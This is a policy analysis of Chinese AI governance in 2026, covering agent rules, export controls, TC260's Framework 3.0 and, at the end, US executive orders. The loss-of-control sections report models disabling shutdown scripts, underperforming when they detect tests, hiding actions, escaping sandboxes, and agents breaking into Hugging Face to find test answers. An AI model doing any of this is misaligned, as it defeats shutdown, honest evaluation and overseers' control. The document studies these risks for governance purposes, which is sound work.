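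Chen complained that automated decisions make it hard to establish who is responsible, but Chinese law was less behind on this point than he implied. Six days before his article came out, the Supreme People's Court had published opinions on the problem. Under these opinions, unless a law provides otherwise, courts should generally hold a party responsible only if it was at fault, and should consider where people used the system, how autonomous it was and how transparent its technology is. A chatbot's provider is liable if the chatbot produces false claims that damage someone's reputation and the provider does not act promptly after that person complains. Zou acknowledges that judges still have to work out what "autonomy" and "transparency" mean in real cases.

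### The opinions on agents

Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* translates the May 2026 opinions on agents and interprets them as a sign that China wants to "deploy first, govern along the way". Much of the policy document covers where China should use agents, from factories and hospitals to courts and public security.

The CAC, the NDRC and MIIT divide decisions into those that only the user may make, those an agent may make with the user's permission, and those it may make alone. Users should always know what an agent is doing on its own and keep the final say. This is a sensible answer to Chen's worry about tools such as OpenClaw.

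Oversight depends on how people use the agent. In sensitive sectors and key industries, the CAC and the relevant regulators are to decide which uses are acceptable and apply registration, testing and product recalls. For entertainment and office work, the agencies rely mainly on companies assessing themselves and on platforms policing their users. They also want early warnings about weaknesses in the add-ons and outside services that agents depend on. Four months later, Chen asked for a larger platform of this kind.

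The opinions do not bind companies directly, and they do not yet specify which tests an agent must pass, such as a diagnostic agent bought by a hospital. The agencies support mandatory standards for healthcare, transport, media and public security, and TC260 has proposed eight agent standards, six of them for the next one to two years, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. These standards will probably set out developers' detailed duties.

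### The draft export controls

China's newest proposal on powerful models came from its commerce ministry. According to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls*, it had led private talks since June 2026 about limiting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) and companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu took part. The options ranged from simple registration to keeping the most capable future models inside China.

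The commerce ministry published a milder draft on 16 October. AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) that the draft lists 23 technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. A company would need permission to deploy a restricted model overseas, but not to let foreigners use it through a website, app or programming interface. The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and simplifies licensing for open-source exports. The ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse.

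Until the final list takes effect, exporters of the technologies listed in the draft must register in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). AI Safety in China described the draft as "not the end of open weight", which seems right given the exemption and the easier licences.

Chen complains that other countries restrict technology in the name of national security, but China also treats some AI as too sensitive to share freely, since it requires licenses to export its best models. Its controls are narrower in some respects than the American ones he attacks, because foreigners can still use Chinese models online.

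### Is a general AI law coming?

China has three unofficial drafts of an AI law. The first, from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, is translated in DigiChina's *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023). A group at the China University of Political Science and Law wrote the second, and the third, from Nanjing University, followed on 9 April 2026.

The Nanjing scholars chose a short "basic law" of 13 pages, compared with about 30 for each of the other two, and left most of the details to later rules. According to AI Safety in China, they would ban some uses, including terrorism, the manipulation of minors and large-scale unlawful surveillance. Uses in critical infrastructure, courts, policing, employment and healthcare would count as high-risk. Four articles also limit how the state itself may use AI, a subject Chen does not include in his six dangers.

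The same month, two articles in state media argued against a general law. One said that "conditions are not ripe", and the other called a systematic law inadvisable because the technology changes too quickly. Chen's request for "specific" laws does not necessarily conflict with these articles, since it could mean either a single AI law or several narrow ones of the kind Chinese regulators already prefer.

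By December, stricter entry rules were still only being proposed in essays. Zhang Hongshi (2026), head of the Guangxi Academy of Social Sciences, argued in the People's Daily for stronger safety assessment, testing and continuous monitoring of high-risk AI applications, with controls on market entry. In *加快构建安全可控的人工智能发展体系*, Zhang also proposed auditable records and a list of forbidden uses. Publication in the Party's main newspaper suggests that these ideas are acceptable to the Party, but the head of a provincial academy does not set national policy.

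### A worked example: publishing a model that can hack

Suppose a Chinese laboratory has trained a model that is very good at finding software flaws and turning them into working attacks. It wants to publish the weights so that anyone can download them.

The first check on developers is ethical review. Under the April 2026 measures, universities, research institutes and companies must set up committees that review AI projects before they go ahead, and some high-risk projects need a second review by outside experts. The draft required committees only "where conditions permit", but MIIT and the other agencies removed that phrase. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated the draft as *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*, which describes the committee's task as confirming that the technology does not endanger lives or undermine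 the Party-led social order.

The review depends heavily on how conscientious the reviewers are. A careful committee would ask about hacking and might order a test, but the laboratory can appoint the committee itself or pay an outside centre to do the review. In spring 2026, two state institutes were still planning standards for how reviewers should assess risk.

If the laboratory then publishes the model's weights but offers no service of its own, the registration system probably does not apply. An article in *Science* by leading Chinese legal experts, summarised by AI Safety in China, explains that Chinese rules focus on companies providing AI services and exempt both scientific research and the open-sourcing of models. Its writers include the lead drafters of the first two unofficial AI laws and employees of Alibaba and DeepSeek.

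Most laboratories also want to run a chatbot, which does require registration. The company must then test its training data and the model's answers against the national standard. Some test questions might concern hacking. TC260's emergency guidelines list "sharing cyberattack, hacking, or data theft techniques" as an example of harmful content, and the police bureau advises companies to recognise and block dangerous requests. A good result would show that the chatbot usually refuses to help an attacker, but the model would keep all its hacking ability, and someone who downloaded the weights could train it to stop refusing.

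The Cybersecurity Law also bans anyone, in a provision outside its AI article, from supplying programs made specifically for breaking into networks or stealing data. The ban would cover a tool sold only for attacks, but probably not a general-purpose model, because breaking into networks is only one of its many uses.

If the export controls take effect as drafted, the laboratory may also need a licence. The exemption for public technology would cover models whose weights are already online. A new model is not public until someone uploads it, so its first release would seem to fall under the simplified procedure for open-source exports. Officials could use that procedure to ask about the model's hacking skills, and would have reason to, since preventing misuse is one of the draft's aims. But AsiaOne's account of the draft mentions no required test.

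After a model is published, each company that builds a public service on it in China must register and assess that service separately. This gives regulators a second chance to find harmful answers. The requirement does nothing about a criminal who runs the model on a private computer, or about anyone outside China.

No binding rule on releasing model weights requires a test for dangerous capabilities or sets a score above which the weights must stay private, so a laboratory can publish them without having measured how well its model hacks. TC260's Framework 3.0 offers guidance on severe risks, but developers are not legally required to follow it. The strictest checks apply to the chatbot, while the people who could most easily turn the model into a weapon would use the downloaded weights.

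### What Moonshot and Zhipu did

Two Chinese developers took precautions in autumn 2026 that no published rule required. Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, released on 23 October. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reported that the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5 to 81 per cent. The previous model had scored 33 per cent.

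Moonshot made a real sacrifice by making the model worse at something that many customers, including security companies, would pay for. But the reduction was only 9.5 points, about a sixth of the 57.5 points the score would otherwise have risen from one model to the next. The published model still scored more than twice as high as its predecessor.

This is probably because hacking draws on general programming skill. A model that can read a large program, understand how its parts interact and notice a mistake can find a security flaw without having studied attacks. Removing attack material takes away some specialised knowledge but leaves that skill. Anyone with the weights could also try to restore the knowledge by training the model further on writing about cyberattacks, which is plentiful online.

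Zhipu instead released GLM-5.3 in stages, as AI Safety in China reported in September. In a staged release, a developer gives some users access before others, or offers the model on its own servers before publishing the weights. The delay gives outsiders time to find problems and software makers time to fix flaws that the model can exploit. While the model runs only on the developer's servers, the developer can also block a suspicious user or withdraw the model.

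Staging protects people only until the weights are public, while Moonshot's change stays in every downloaded copy, at least until someone retrains it. A cautious laboratory could do both, and Moonshot partly did. It published the weights of K3.1 Pro on 4 November, twelve days after the release, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). That gave the owners of hospital or factory software little time to find and repair serious flaws.

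Informal pressure may have influenced these decisions. Zhipu had been part of the commerce ministry's talks since the summer. Moonshot released its model a week after the draft export controls appeared, but it must have chosen the training material earlier, so the draft cannot explain that choice. The company may have expected restrictions or thought the stronger version too dangerous to publish. Either way, a competitor remained free to publish a model that scored 90.5 per cent.

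### What would the ministry's proposals add?

A law on research and development could cover a laboratory's work before it published anything, which the registration system does not. Stronger security reviews could keep dangerous or unreliable models out of power stations and banks. A monitoring platform could help officials notice when hackers use several Chinese chatbots in the same way. Closer coordination might give regulators who mostly know about content access to the MSS's knowledge of foreign hacking groups.

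None of this necessarily closes the gap in the example. In China Daily's account, Chen does not propose a mandatory test of hacking skill or a limit on publishing weights. A law on AI research might include these measures or only repeat that researchers should be ethical. The platform would also be much better at monitoring services that companies run than copies of a model on private computers.

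The unofficial proposals partly share this weakness. Zhang proposes stricter assessment for high-risk applications, and the Nanjing scholars mostly define high risk by how people use a system. Their list also includes some abilities, such as large-scale dissemination and social mobilisation, but not hacking. Rules based on use work well for a medical assistant with a known purpose but badly for downloadable weights, because the developer cannot know what people will do with them.

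Other analysts expect Beijing to deal with open weights more directly. Jamestown's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* says the government may introduce "tiered governance", which would treat models differently according to their risk. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026) suggests that limits may now be necessary. But in July Xi told the World Artificial Intelligence Conference to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source", though he also warned about AI's risks in the same speech.

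### Would tighter oversight slow Chinese firms?

Chinese developers have good reasons to fear delay. The Wire China noted that a day after Moonshot published Kimi K3 in July 2026, the model had overtaken Anthropic's Fable 5 on a well-known leaderboard for website programming. Rivals release new models so often that Moonshot might have missed that lead and the publicity if a review had held up the release for two months.

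Tighter oversight could hurt small companies most. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* explains that open release helps Chinese start-ups attract investors and talent. They also have too few chips to serve many users while training their next model, and publishing the weights lets others supply the computing power. A long review and a large compliance department would be harder for a start-up to manage than for Alibaba.

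The state has its own interest in rapid AI development. A speaker on Sinica Podcast's *Trivium China Podcast* described officials as balancing the competitiveness of Chinese models against their cybersecurity risks and how controllable they are. Officials have hoped for about 15 years that China would produce technology the rest of the world would adopt, and they will be reluctant to hold back the models that are finally doing so.

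The official reply is that security and development go together. The 新华网 commentary says that making AI safe and controllable does not mean putting it in shackles, and repeats Xi's comparison of AI to a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily. Chen's article makes the same argument. Article 3 of the Cybersecurity Law likewise requires "overall planning for development and security", as translated in CSET's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China*.

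The reply is partly right. A bank will not buy an agent that might empty its accounts, so a trusted test can help a good company find customers. The experts who wrote in *Science* consider the existing rules friendly to innovation, yet they favour "a more cautious approach" to frontier models because people might misuse open ones. Two of them work for companies that publish open models. Moonshot's experience also suggests that a developer can exercise some caution and still compete, since Raschka reported that K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models on Artificial Analysis's Progress Index on 3 December.

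Regulators also listen to industry. When the CAC and four other agencies finished their rules on AI companions in April 2026, they limited them to services that offer continuous emotional interaction and left out tutoring and office tools. They also dropped a requirement that a human take over the conversation in emergencies such as suicidal thoughts, and instead asked providers to take "necessary intervention measures" and reach a guardian or emergency contact. But they tightened protections for children. A law on AI research would probably go through similar bargaining, so the final version may be less demanding than Chen's article sounds.

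But the reply doesn't address the hard cases, in which a safer choice takes more time or reduces ability. Moonshot's 81 per cent was such a choice, and the slogan about a fast and steady horse doesn't help decide whether the right score was 90, 81 or 33. Zou comes closer to admitting the problem when he writes that customer service bots and office assistants would struggle under rules that considered only security. He recommends that officials keep adjusting the rules as they learn from experience.

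Continual adjustment suits services that run on a company's own servers. If an agent in a hospital starts making mistakes, the regulator can order a recall, and the company can correct the agent and put it back into use. But if a published model turns out to be better at hacking than its developer realised, the regulator can't recall the copies people have already downloaded.

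## Do Chinese authorities also fear AI escaping human control?

Developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, because they cannot recall them. Chinese officials also discuss loss of control (*shikong*) in another sense, in which the AI system itself stops following human direction. A standards committee was the main user of the phrase in 2024, and by 2026 Xi Jinping was using it in speeches.

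Chen Yixin does not include loss of human control among his six dangers. In the Chinese text that 金融界 carried, people cause nearly all the AI harms he describes. He worries that outsiders will take over the agent program OpenClaw, not that it might act by itself. His phrase "AI against AI" also refers to attackers and defenders using AI as a tool against each other. China Daily's account of his remedies does not mention loss of control either.

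The ministry has shown some concern about loss of control. Four days after the article came out, it described how agents linked to OpenAI had taken over a German wiki without anyone telling them to. But the fullest Chinese statements on the subject come from Xi and the bodies around the CAC.

### What the Party leadership has said since 2024

In July 2024 the Party's Central Committee held its Third Plenum, a meeting that sets the direction of reform for years ahead, and resolved to create a system for supervising AI safety. The commitment was part of one sentence in a passage on public safety that also covered food, medicines and biological hazards. The Committee did not explain which dangers it had in mind, and the word it used, *anquan*, can mean either "safety" or "security".

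Xi went further at the Politburo's study session in April 2025. He said that AI brought "unprecedented risks and challenges" as well as unprecedented opportunities, and asked for monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep the technology "safe, reliable and controllable". The last phrase is weaker evidence of alarm than it looks, because Xi had already used it at the Politburo's 2018 session on AI, four years before ChatGPT. In Chinese technology policy, "controllable" has also long described computer systems that foreign suppliers cannot cut off or spy through, so a call for controllable AI may simply be a call for Chinese AI.

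Xi's speech to the World Artificial Intelligence Conference on 17 July 2026 is much harder to read that way. According to 新华网's commentary, he said that people must ensure AI "always remains under human control", and that the faster the technology develops, the more promptly they must improve their safeguards against losing control of it. He also called for AI to be a "trusted tool" of humanity. These remarks are about humans controlling machines, not about foreign suppliers.

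The warning was the second of four points in the speech, after one on openness and innovation. It was probably not a reaction to that month's best-known incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The break-in happened in mid-July and OpenAI admitted responsibility some days later, but a speech by Xi takes much longer to prepare.

Chinese officials and state media returned to the subject repeatedly over the next two months. On 5 August China News Service carried advice on how to guard against AI that "acts on its own". The CAC's press conference of 1 September, where Wang Lihong listed five areas of AI risk, also touched on loss of control and on the permissions and limits of agents, according to the Chinese news site Jiemian (界面). Six days later, in *读懂人工智能的“千里马之喻”*, Gu Yekai (2026) explained to People's Daily readers Xi's comparison of AI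 to a fine horse. Gu wrote that a horse without reins could turn into a "wild horse" beyond human command, but also that AI has no consciousness of its own and that whether it does good or harm depends on the people using it, their methods and their aims. Those two ideas do not fit together very well, because if AI escaped human command, its users would no longer decide whether it did good or harm.

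### Framework 3.0 and its legal standing

The most detailed official treatment is *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), which TC260 released on 14 September, the day after Chen's article, at the opening of the national cybersecurity week in Jinan. The China Academy of Cyberspace Studies, the CAC's data and technology centre, research institutes and companies helped to write it, according to 网信中国's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The ministry of state security is not among the named contributors.

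Framework 3.0 is guidance and creates no legal duties. Wen Yuheng, who teaches AI law at the China University of Political Science and Law, told the state broadcaster that regulators may still use it as a benchmark when supervising companies, according to China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026). In the Chinese version of the interview, on 央视新闻, Wen calls it a ruler for measuring companies. A developer that expects an inspection therefore has some reason to follow the framework, just as it has some reason to follow TC260's voluntary content standard.

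In the preface, TC260 writes that AI has moved from "answering questions" to "performing tasks", and that dangers in cyberspace are spreading into the physical world as a result. It also says that a self-accelerating trend of recursive self-improvement has already appeared. In this process, an AI system helps to build a better one, which is then more useful for building the next. TC260 adds that the technology's speed and direction might exceed what humans can foresee and control, and that this calls for "attention and vigilance".

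That is a striking statement from a committee under China's internet regulator, because many Western researchers worry most about AI self-improvement. If each generation of AI arrives faster than the last, regulators who revise their guidance once a year will fall further behind every year. Yet in the preface TC260 only asks people to watch the trend, and does not propose slowing it. It opens its principles by calling the promotion of AI innovation the "first priority", although it also wants work on shared international rules for catastrophic AI risks.

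### Three classes of risk

TC260 sorts risks by where they come from.

| Class | Source of the danger | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Inherent | Flaws in models, algorithms, data or computing facilities | Invented answers, poisoned training data, models that get round their safeguards |
| Application | Misuse, attacks and failures when people put AI to work | Hijacked agents, robots that injure people, automated hacking |
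| Derivative | AI's wider effects on society, culture and the environment | Damage to social structures and ethical norms, possible escape from human control |

TC260 formally places escape from human control in the third class, but it covers the early signs in the other two. Under inherent risks, it says that a model trying to finish a task may obtain permissions or outside resources without authorisation, deceive its testers, hide its real abilities or refuse a user's instructions. A boxed passage gives cases from industry reports. Some models, told to shut down, altered or disabled the shutdown script and kept working. Others detected that they were being tested and deliberately performed worse, or concealed what they had done. At least one model broke out of an isolated test environment and into real outside systems to improve its score.

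TC260 concludes that such behaviour makes it harder to interrupt a system and harder to trust a safety test. The second problem undermines much of TC260's other advice. Regulators can respond to most dangers by testing more, but a model that detects a test and behaves well during it will pass however often they repeat it.

TC260's list of application risks includes agents that start with a legitimate goal, break the rules to reach it and launch a cyberattack that nobody ordered. TC260 writes that in a severe case this could cause a large incident without warning. This is the danger closest to Chen's second one, but it involves no human attacker.

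TC260 lists four other kinds of weakness in agents. Someone may steal an agent's credentials or give it too much authority. The agent may misunderstand what the user wants or drift from the goal. The tools it uses may be compromised, and its stored memories may be wrong, polluted or stolen. Most of these are ordinary computer security problems, which a company can reduce with standard methods such as narrower permissions.

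The document is partly political. Among the inherent risks, alongside models that invent facts, TC260 also lists the danger that "individual countries" will use export controls to cut off chips and software, which repeats Chen's complaint about technology controls. The document is equally political in what it omits. TC260 names no company in the boxed passage on disobedient models, and so avoids saying that the best-known cases were American.

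TC260 is more even-handed than Chen on open models. It writes that outsiders cannot easily audit the safeguards of a closed model. Its other point, a criticism of China's own industry, is that users of an open model can weaken or remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot repair every copy.

### From a future scenario to reported incidents

TC260 has described loss of control in every version of the framework, in less speculative terms each time. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, published the first version in English as *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024). That version was meant to put China's Global AI Governance Initiative into practice. In it, TC260 wrote that nobody could rule out a future AI that acquires resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware and competes with humans for control. *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping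 human control* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times, identifies this as the first explicit scenario of its kind in a Chinese framework.

| | Version 1.0, 9 September 2024 | Version 2.0, 15 September 2025 | Version 3.0, 14 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main risk classes | Inherent and application | Adds derivative risks, such as effects on jobs | Keeps all three, with separate entries for agents and robots |
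| Loss of control | A future AI might seek power and compete with humans | A sudden leap in intelligence might come first | Includes reported cases, and a warning about self-improvement |
| Principle on the subject | None | "Trusted application, preventing loss of control" | Keeps it, names agents and adds Xi's words on human control |
| Grading of risks | No grading principles | First grading principles | More emphasis on matching measures to the grade |

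The sudden leap in version 2.0 matters because it means people might not see the danger coming. An expert commentary on the website of the CAC, China's lead AI regulator, later explained that the new principle was meant to guard against risks to human survival, including a scenario of "AI breaking loose", The Straits Times reported. By 2025, the site was carrying language about human survival that many readers would associate with researchers in California.

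TC260 begins the version 3.0 principle by asking for stronger prevention of "prominent risks such as loss of control over agent behaviour", then repeats part of Xi's July speech almost word for word. In interview excerpts in China Daily, Wen said this attention to agents reflects a structural change. In the internet era, people carried real-world activity into virtual space, whereas an agent's actions there now affect the real world.

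TC260 may have changed the text between versions because it became more worried about a takeover by powerful AI. Or it may have found a more manageable version of the problem, in which "loss of control" means that a software agent exceeded its permissions. Engineers can limit what an agent is allowed to access, but they have no standard way to prepare for a sudden leap in intelligence. The text supports both explanations, because the preface deals with self-improving AI and the principle deals mostly with agents, but the second explanation accounts for more of the new material.

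### How the grading works, and where it may fail

A grade is meant to show companies and regulators how much precaution a system needs. Version 2.0 introduced grading, according to SESEC, and an appendix to version 3.0 sets out the principles. TC260 bases the grade on the setting in which people use the system, how intelligent it is and how widely people use it.

Suppose a small firm uses an AI assistant to summarise its meetings. The setting is harmless, the scale is small and the assistant does little by itself, so the grade should be low. If a power company lets an agent switch equipment on and off across a province, the setting and scale are far more dangerous, so the agent needs stricter limits even if it is built on the same model.

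This is a sensible way to grade products, but it works less well for a new model still in the laboratory, which has no customers and no setting. Only the measure of intelligence would then indicate a risk. The July break-in happened in such a situation, since one of the two models involved was unreleased and both were taking a test. TC260 gives separate safety guidelines for research and development, but a grade that depends on use will tend to be lowest when developers know least about what they have built.

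The appendix on managing the risks of agents is the longest of the three, at nine pages of the 48-page Chinese text. The grading principles take up three pages and the principles of trustworthy AI two. The difference suggests that TC260 expects companies to need more help with agents. The May opinions on agents had already listed "operational loss of control" as a security risk and asked developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour.

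Testing is meant to put these measures into practice. Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies described a system in which companies assess themselves, outside bodies verify the results and regulators carry out spot checks, according to 央视新闻's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026). But Wang Zhiwei, from the CAC's data and technology centre, said China still lacked regular professional testing for polluted training data, back doors in open-source components and the strength of safeguards. If regulators cannot yet test safeguards regularly, they are some way from being able to tell whether a model is hiding its abilities.

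### What Chinese experts make of the incidents

The Hugging Face break-in gave Chinese writers a concrete case. Zhong Yan (2026) began *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？*, published on the website of the Party journal *Qiushi*, by saying that what people had long worried about had finally happened. OpenAI had lowered its models' safety limits to test how well they could hack, but had not given them direct internet access. The models got online anyway, inferred that Hugging Face might hold material about the test, and broke in to look for it. Zhong compares them to a student who climbs out of the exam hall and searches the teacher's desk for the answers.

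Zhong's explanation is close to the standard Western one. It uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. The AI turns the whole Earth into them, without malice, because everything else is either raw material or an obstacle. Zhong concludes that an agent may reach a harmful result through hundreds or thousands of small steps, so checking that each of its answers is safe does not make the whole task safe. The argument also applies to China's registration tests, which check individual answers, although Zhong does not say so.

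Zhong cites both sides of the scientific dispute: Geoffrey Hinton estimates a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI escapes control completely, while Yann LeCun thinks people are projecting human behaviour onto machines. Zhong sides with those who think the risk is real. Zhong then blames American policy, describing it as market-led and inattentive to safety, and presents the break-in as an example of the result. One incident at one company is weak evidence for a judgement about national policy. Zhong also criticises the European Union for regulating so strictly that it harms innovation, a comparison that favours China by placing it between the two.

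A calmer and more useful account came in October from Hu Naying, deputy head of safety governance at the AI institute of CAICT, a state think tank under MIIT. In *AI越界警示* (2026), Hu wrote that the incidents did not prove that AI was generally out of control, let alone conscious. Some tests were run without protections that ordinary users would have had, and reading published test material is much less harmful than breaking into a working system. Hu still saw a gap opening between what models can do and the constraints on them, and wanted China to act before the problem spread.

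Hu reports that CAICT, a Chinese state institute, tried to reproduce the reported behaviour and found that some frontier models, under particular test conditions, exceeded their authority and attacked real systems. This is more persuasive than commentary on an American scandal because the institute observed the behaviour in its own tests. Hu does not identify the models, so the result does not show whether Chinese models behave better or worse.

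Hu traces the behaviour to three weaknesses. Developers reward models for completing tasks and pay too little attention to how the models complete them. They rely on written instructions where they need physical or technical barriers, for example by telling a model not to go online but leaving the network connected. And they test a model once, although it may later receive new tools and wider permissions. All three are engineering faults that people can correct, and they can lead to the behaviour even if the model does not want power.

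To address these risks, Hu proposes independent tests of highly autonomous models before release, new tests after major changes, incident reports, human confirmation when an agent handles money or machinery, and protection for model weights. Hu also wants to grade models by their abilities and potential harm, starting in research and testing. This would cover models still in the laboratory, which TC260's grading handles badly, and it goes further than any of Chen's proposals in China Daily's summary.

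### A manageable technology, or a shared fear?

Brian Tse, head of the Beijing-based AI safety consultancy Concordia AI, told AFP that the Chinese government treats AI as a general-purpose technology, "not a 'god-in-a-box'". In this view, AI resembles electricity or the car, which brought enormous benefits and which governments learned to manage through regulation. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) similarly describes Chinese policymakers as mostly seeing AI as powerful but governable.

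Much of the official record fits this view. TC260 puts innovation first, Gu puts the rider in charge of the horse, and China's binding rules deal mainly with content and services. One state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control only a medium-to-low priority. Its analysts may think loss of control unlikely, or just further away than fraud and data leaks, and the think tank does not decide what regulators do.

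Other observers see Chinese thinking moving closer to Western safety concerns. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that China had begun to talk more concretely about catastrophic risks from frontier AI. It pointed to the China AI Safety and Development Association, which launched in February 2025 and describes itself as the counterpart of foreign AI safety institutes. An expert named Hong told China Daily that version 2.0 aligned China further with international norms. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told AFP that China and the United States were developing "a more realistic and shared understanding" of the risks.

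Chinese and American views appear to converge more on what the danger is than on what to do about it. TC260's boxed passage could appear in an American laboratory's safety report with few changes, and so could the preface on self-improvement. But similar wording is weak evidence of shared fear, because an official who copies a foreign list of risks may not worry about them.

Tse's account partly reconciles the two views, since a government can believe that a technology is manageable and still become more worried about managing it. He told AFP that jumps in ability, incidents that served as "warning shots" and the automation of AI development had all made the subject a higher priority for Beijing. Kevin Xu, the hedge fund founder, expected the cybersecurity effects of agents acting without human oversight to "rank very high" among Beijing's concerns. Both men are outside the government, and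 neither claims to report what the leadership says in private.

Propaganda explains some of the tone of Chinese state media in July 2026 but little of the technical work. Zhong's article invites the cynical interpretation that state media may talk about loss of control because the famous failures have been American. But TC260 included the scenario in the first version of its framework in September 2024, almost two years before the Hugging Face break-in, and CAICT would not have needed to run its own tests if it only wanted to embarrass OpenAI.

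On present evidence, Tse is right about Chinese officials' main attitude, and their worry about losing control of AI is growing. They are planning for loss of control as a serious fault in a technology they intend to spread through the economy as fast as they can, but "fear" is too strong a word for most of what they have published.

Future decisions could change that judgement. If regulators keep tying their rules to particular uses, leave tests for deception and autonomous hacking voluntary, and respond to each incident with advice to users, the view of AI as an ordinary technology will look correct. A mandatory test for dangerous abilities before release would be evidence of real convergence. So would a decision to hold back a leading Chinese model because it had resisted control, even though the delay hurt the company and China's position in the race. Funding for research on keeping advanced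 AI under control would also be informative, since such research brings few immediate sales and mostly appeals to people who expect to need it.

How officials respond to failures by Chinese models would help to show whether their worry is sincere or a way to criticise America. In August 2026 Kimi K3, a Chinese model made by Moonshot, got round the test environment that Britain's AI Security Institute had built to contain it, The Straits Times reported. If the MSS published a notice about Kimi K3 as detailed as its one on the German wiki, and again demanded prompt disclosure, that would be good evidence that it objects to the behaviour wherever the model comes from.

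## How does Washington describe the same risks, and is its approach still deregulatory?

For most of 2025, the White House treated losing the AI race to China as the main danger, and regulation as something that could cause it. Under this deregulatory framing, rules on AI are mainly an obstacle to innovation and American leadership. President Trump's officials still make that argument, but in 2026 they also set up a government test for the most capable models, ordered Anthropic to keep two models away from foreigners, and fought the company in court.

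### The orders and the plan of 2025

Trump revoked President Biden's main AI order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, according to *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119* in the legal database CounselStack. Biden's order had required developers of the largest models to share their safety test results with the government. Three days after revoking it, Trump signed *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), an order that made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". He also told officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with that policy.

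The January order requires nothing of AI companies, and ETO AGORA's policy database entry, *Executive Order on Removing Barriers To American Leadership In Artificial Intelligence* (2025), classes it as applying mainly to government. In the order, Trump mentions only one possible fault in AI systems, the political one of "ideological bias or engineered social agendas".

The order also called for an action plan, which came out on 23 July 2025. In his foreword to the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), Trump calls for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The plan's first pillar opens with the removal of red tape because AI is "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage", as quoted by Construction Dive. Trump signed three executive orders alongside the plan, on "woke" AI, exports of American AI systems and faster construction of data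 centres, according to Tech Policy Press (2025). The plan itself sets only nonbinding goals, as the law firm McDermott Will & Schulte's *White House releases "America's AI Action Plan"* (2025) explains, so it had practical effect only where an agency acted on it.

The White House wanted fewer rules for American companies at home. It also wanted wider export controls to keep American AI technology from adversaries, according to PYMNTS's *President Trump's AI Action Plan Calls for Chatbot Free Speech*. Its aim of further restricting what reached China helps to explain what it did in June 2026.

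Individual American states were meanwhile writing their own AI laws. The Senate had removed a proposed moratorium on such laws from a large budget bill in July 2025. On 11 December, Trump tried to achieve part of the moratorium's aim himself. In the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he argues that companies "must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation" if America is to win. He writes that fifty sets of rules are hard to follow, particularly for start-ups, that some states regulate beyond their borders, and that some put ideological bias into models. His example is a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination, which he says might force a model to give false results.

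In his December order, Trump told the attorney general to create a task force whose only job is to challenge such laws in court, and told the commerce secretary to list the most onerous ones. States on the list would lose some leftover federal broadband money. Trump also asked his advisers to draft a bill that would override conflicting state laws, but not those on child safety, data centre infrastructure or the states' own use of AI.

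An executive order cannot cancel a state law, so this one depends on judges and legislators. It has had some effect. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) reported in June that the Justice Department had joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against the Colorado law. But New York and California had passed a series of laws on frontier models. In October 2026 the administration's AI website, *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, still presented the plan and the orders as current policy.

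### A government test, if the developer agrees

By May 2026, a month after Anthropic announced Mythos, the administration had a new order on powerful models ready to sign. The White House invited AI executives to the signing ceremony, then abruptly postponed it (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). Trump said on 21 May that he did not want to do anything to "get in the way of" America's lead in AI, according to the blog post *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (binarybreakaway, 2026).

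He signed a nearly identical text on 2 June. The lobbying firm BGR (2026) found two notable differences, one of which was how long the government could have a model before its developer shared it with other partners. The May draft allowed up to 90 days, while the signed order allows 30. Some in the industry had pushed for 14.

The procedure, as set out in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), works like this:

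1. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects sensitive government networks, leads classified tests of hacking ability. Its director decides when a model counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer may ask whether a model it is still building would count.
3. If it would, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
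4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that they can use their early access to protect critical infrastructure.

Every step after the first requires the developer's consent. Trump adds that nothing in this part of the order authorises a mandatory licence for developing, publishing or releasing a model. He is firmer with federal agencies, which had 30 days to start improving the defences of government networks. The Treasury also had 30 days to set up a clearinghouse where officials and companies would find and check software flaws and decide which to fix first.

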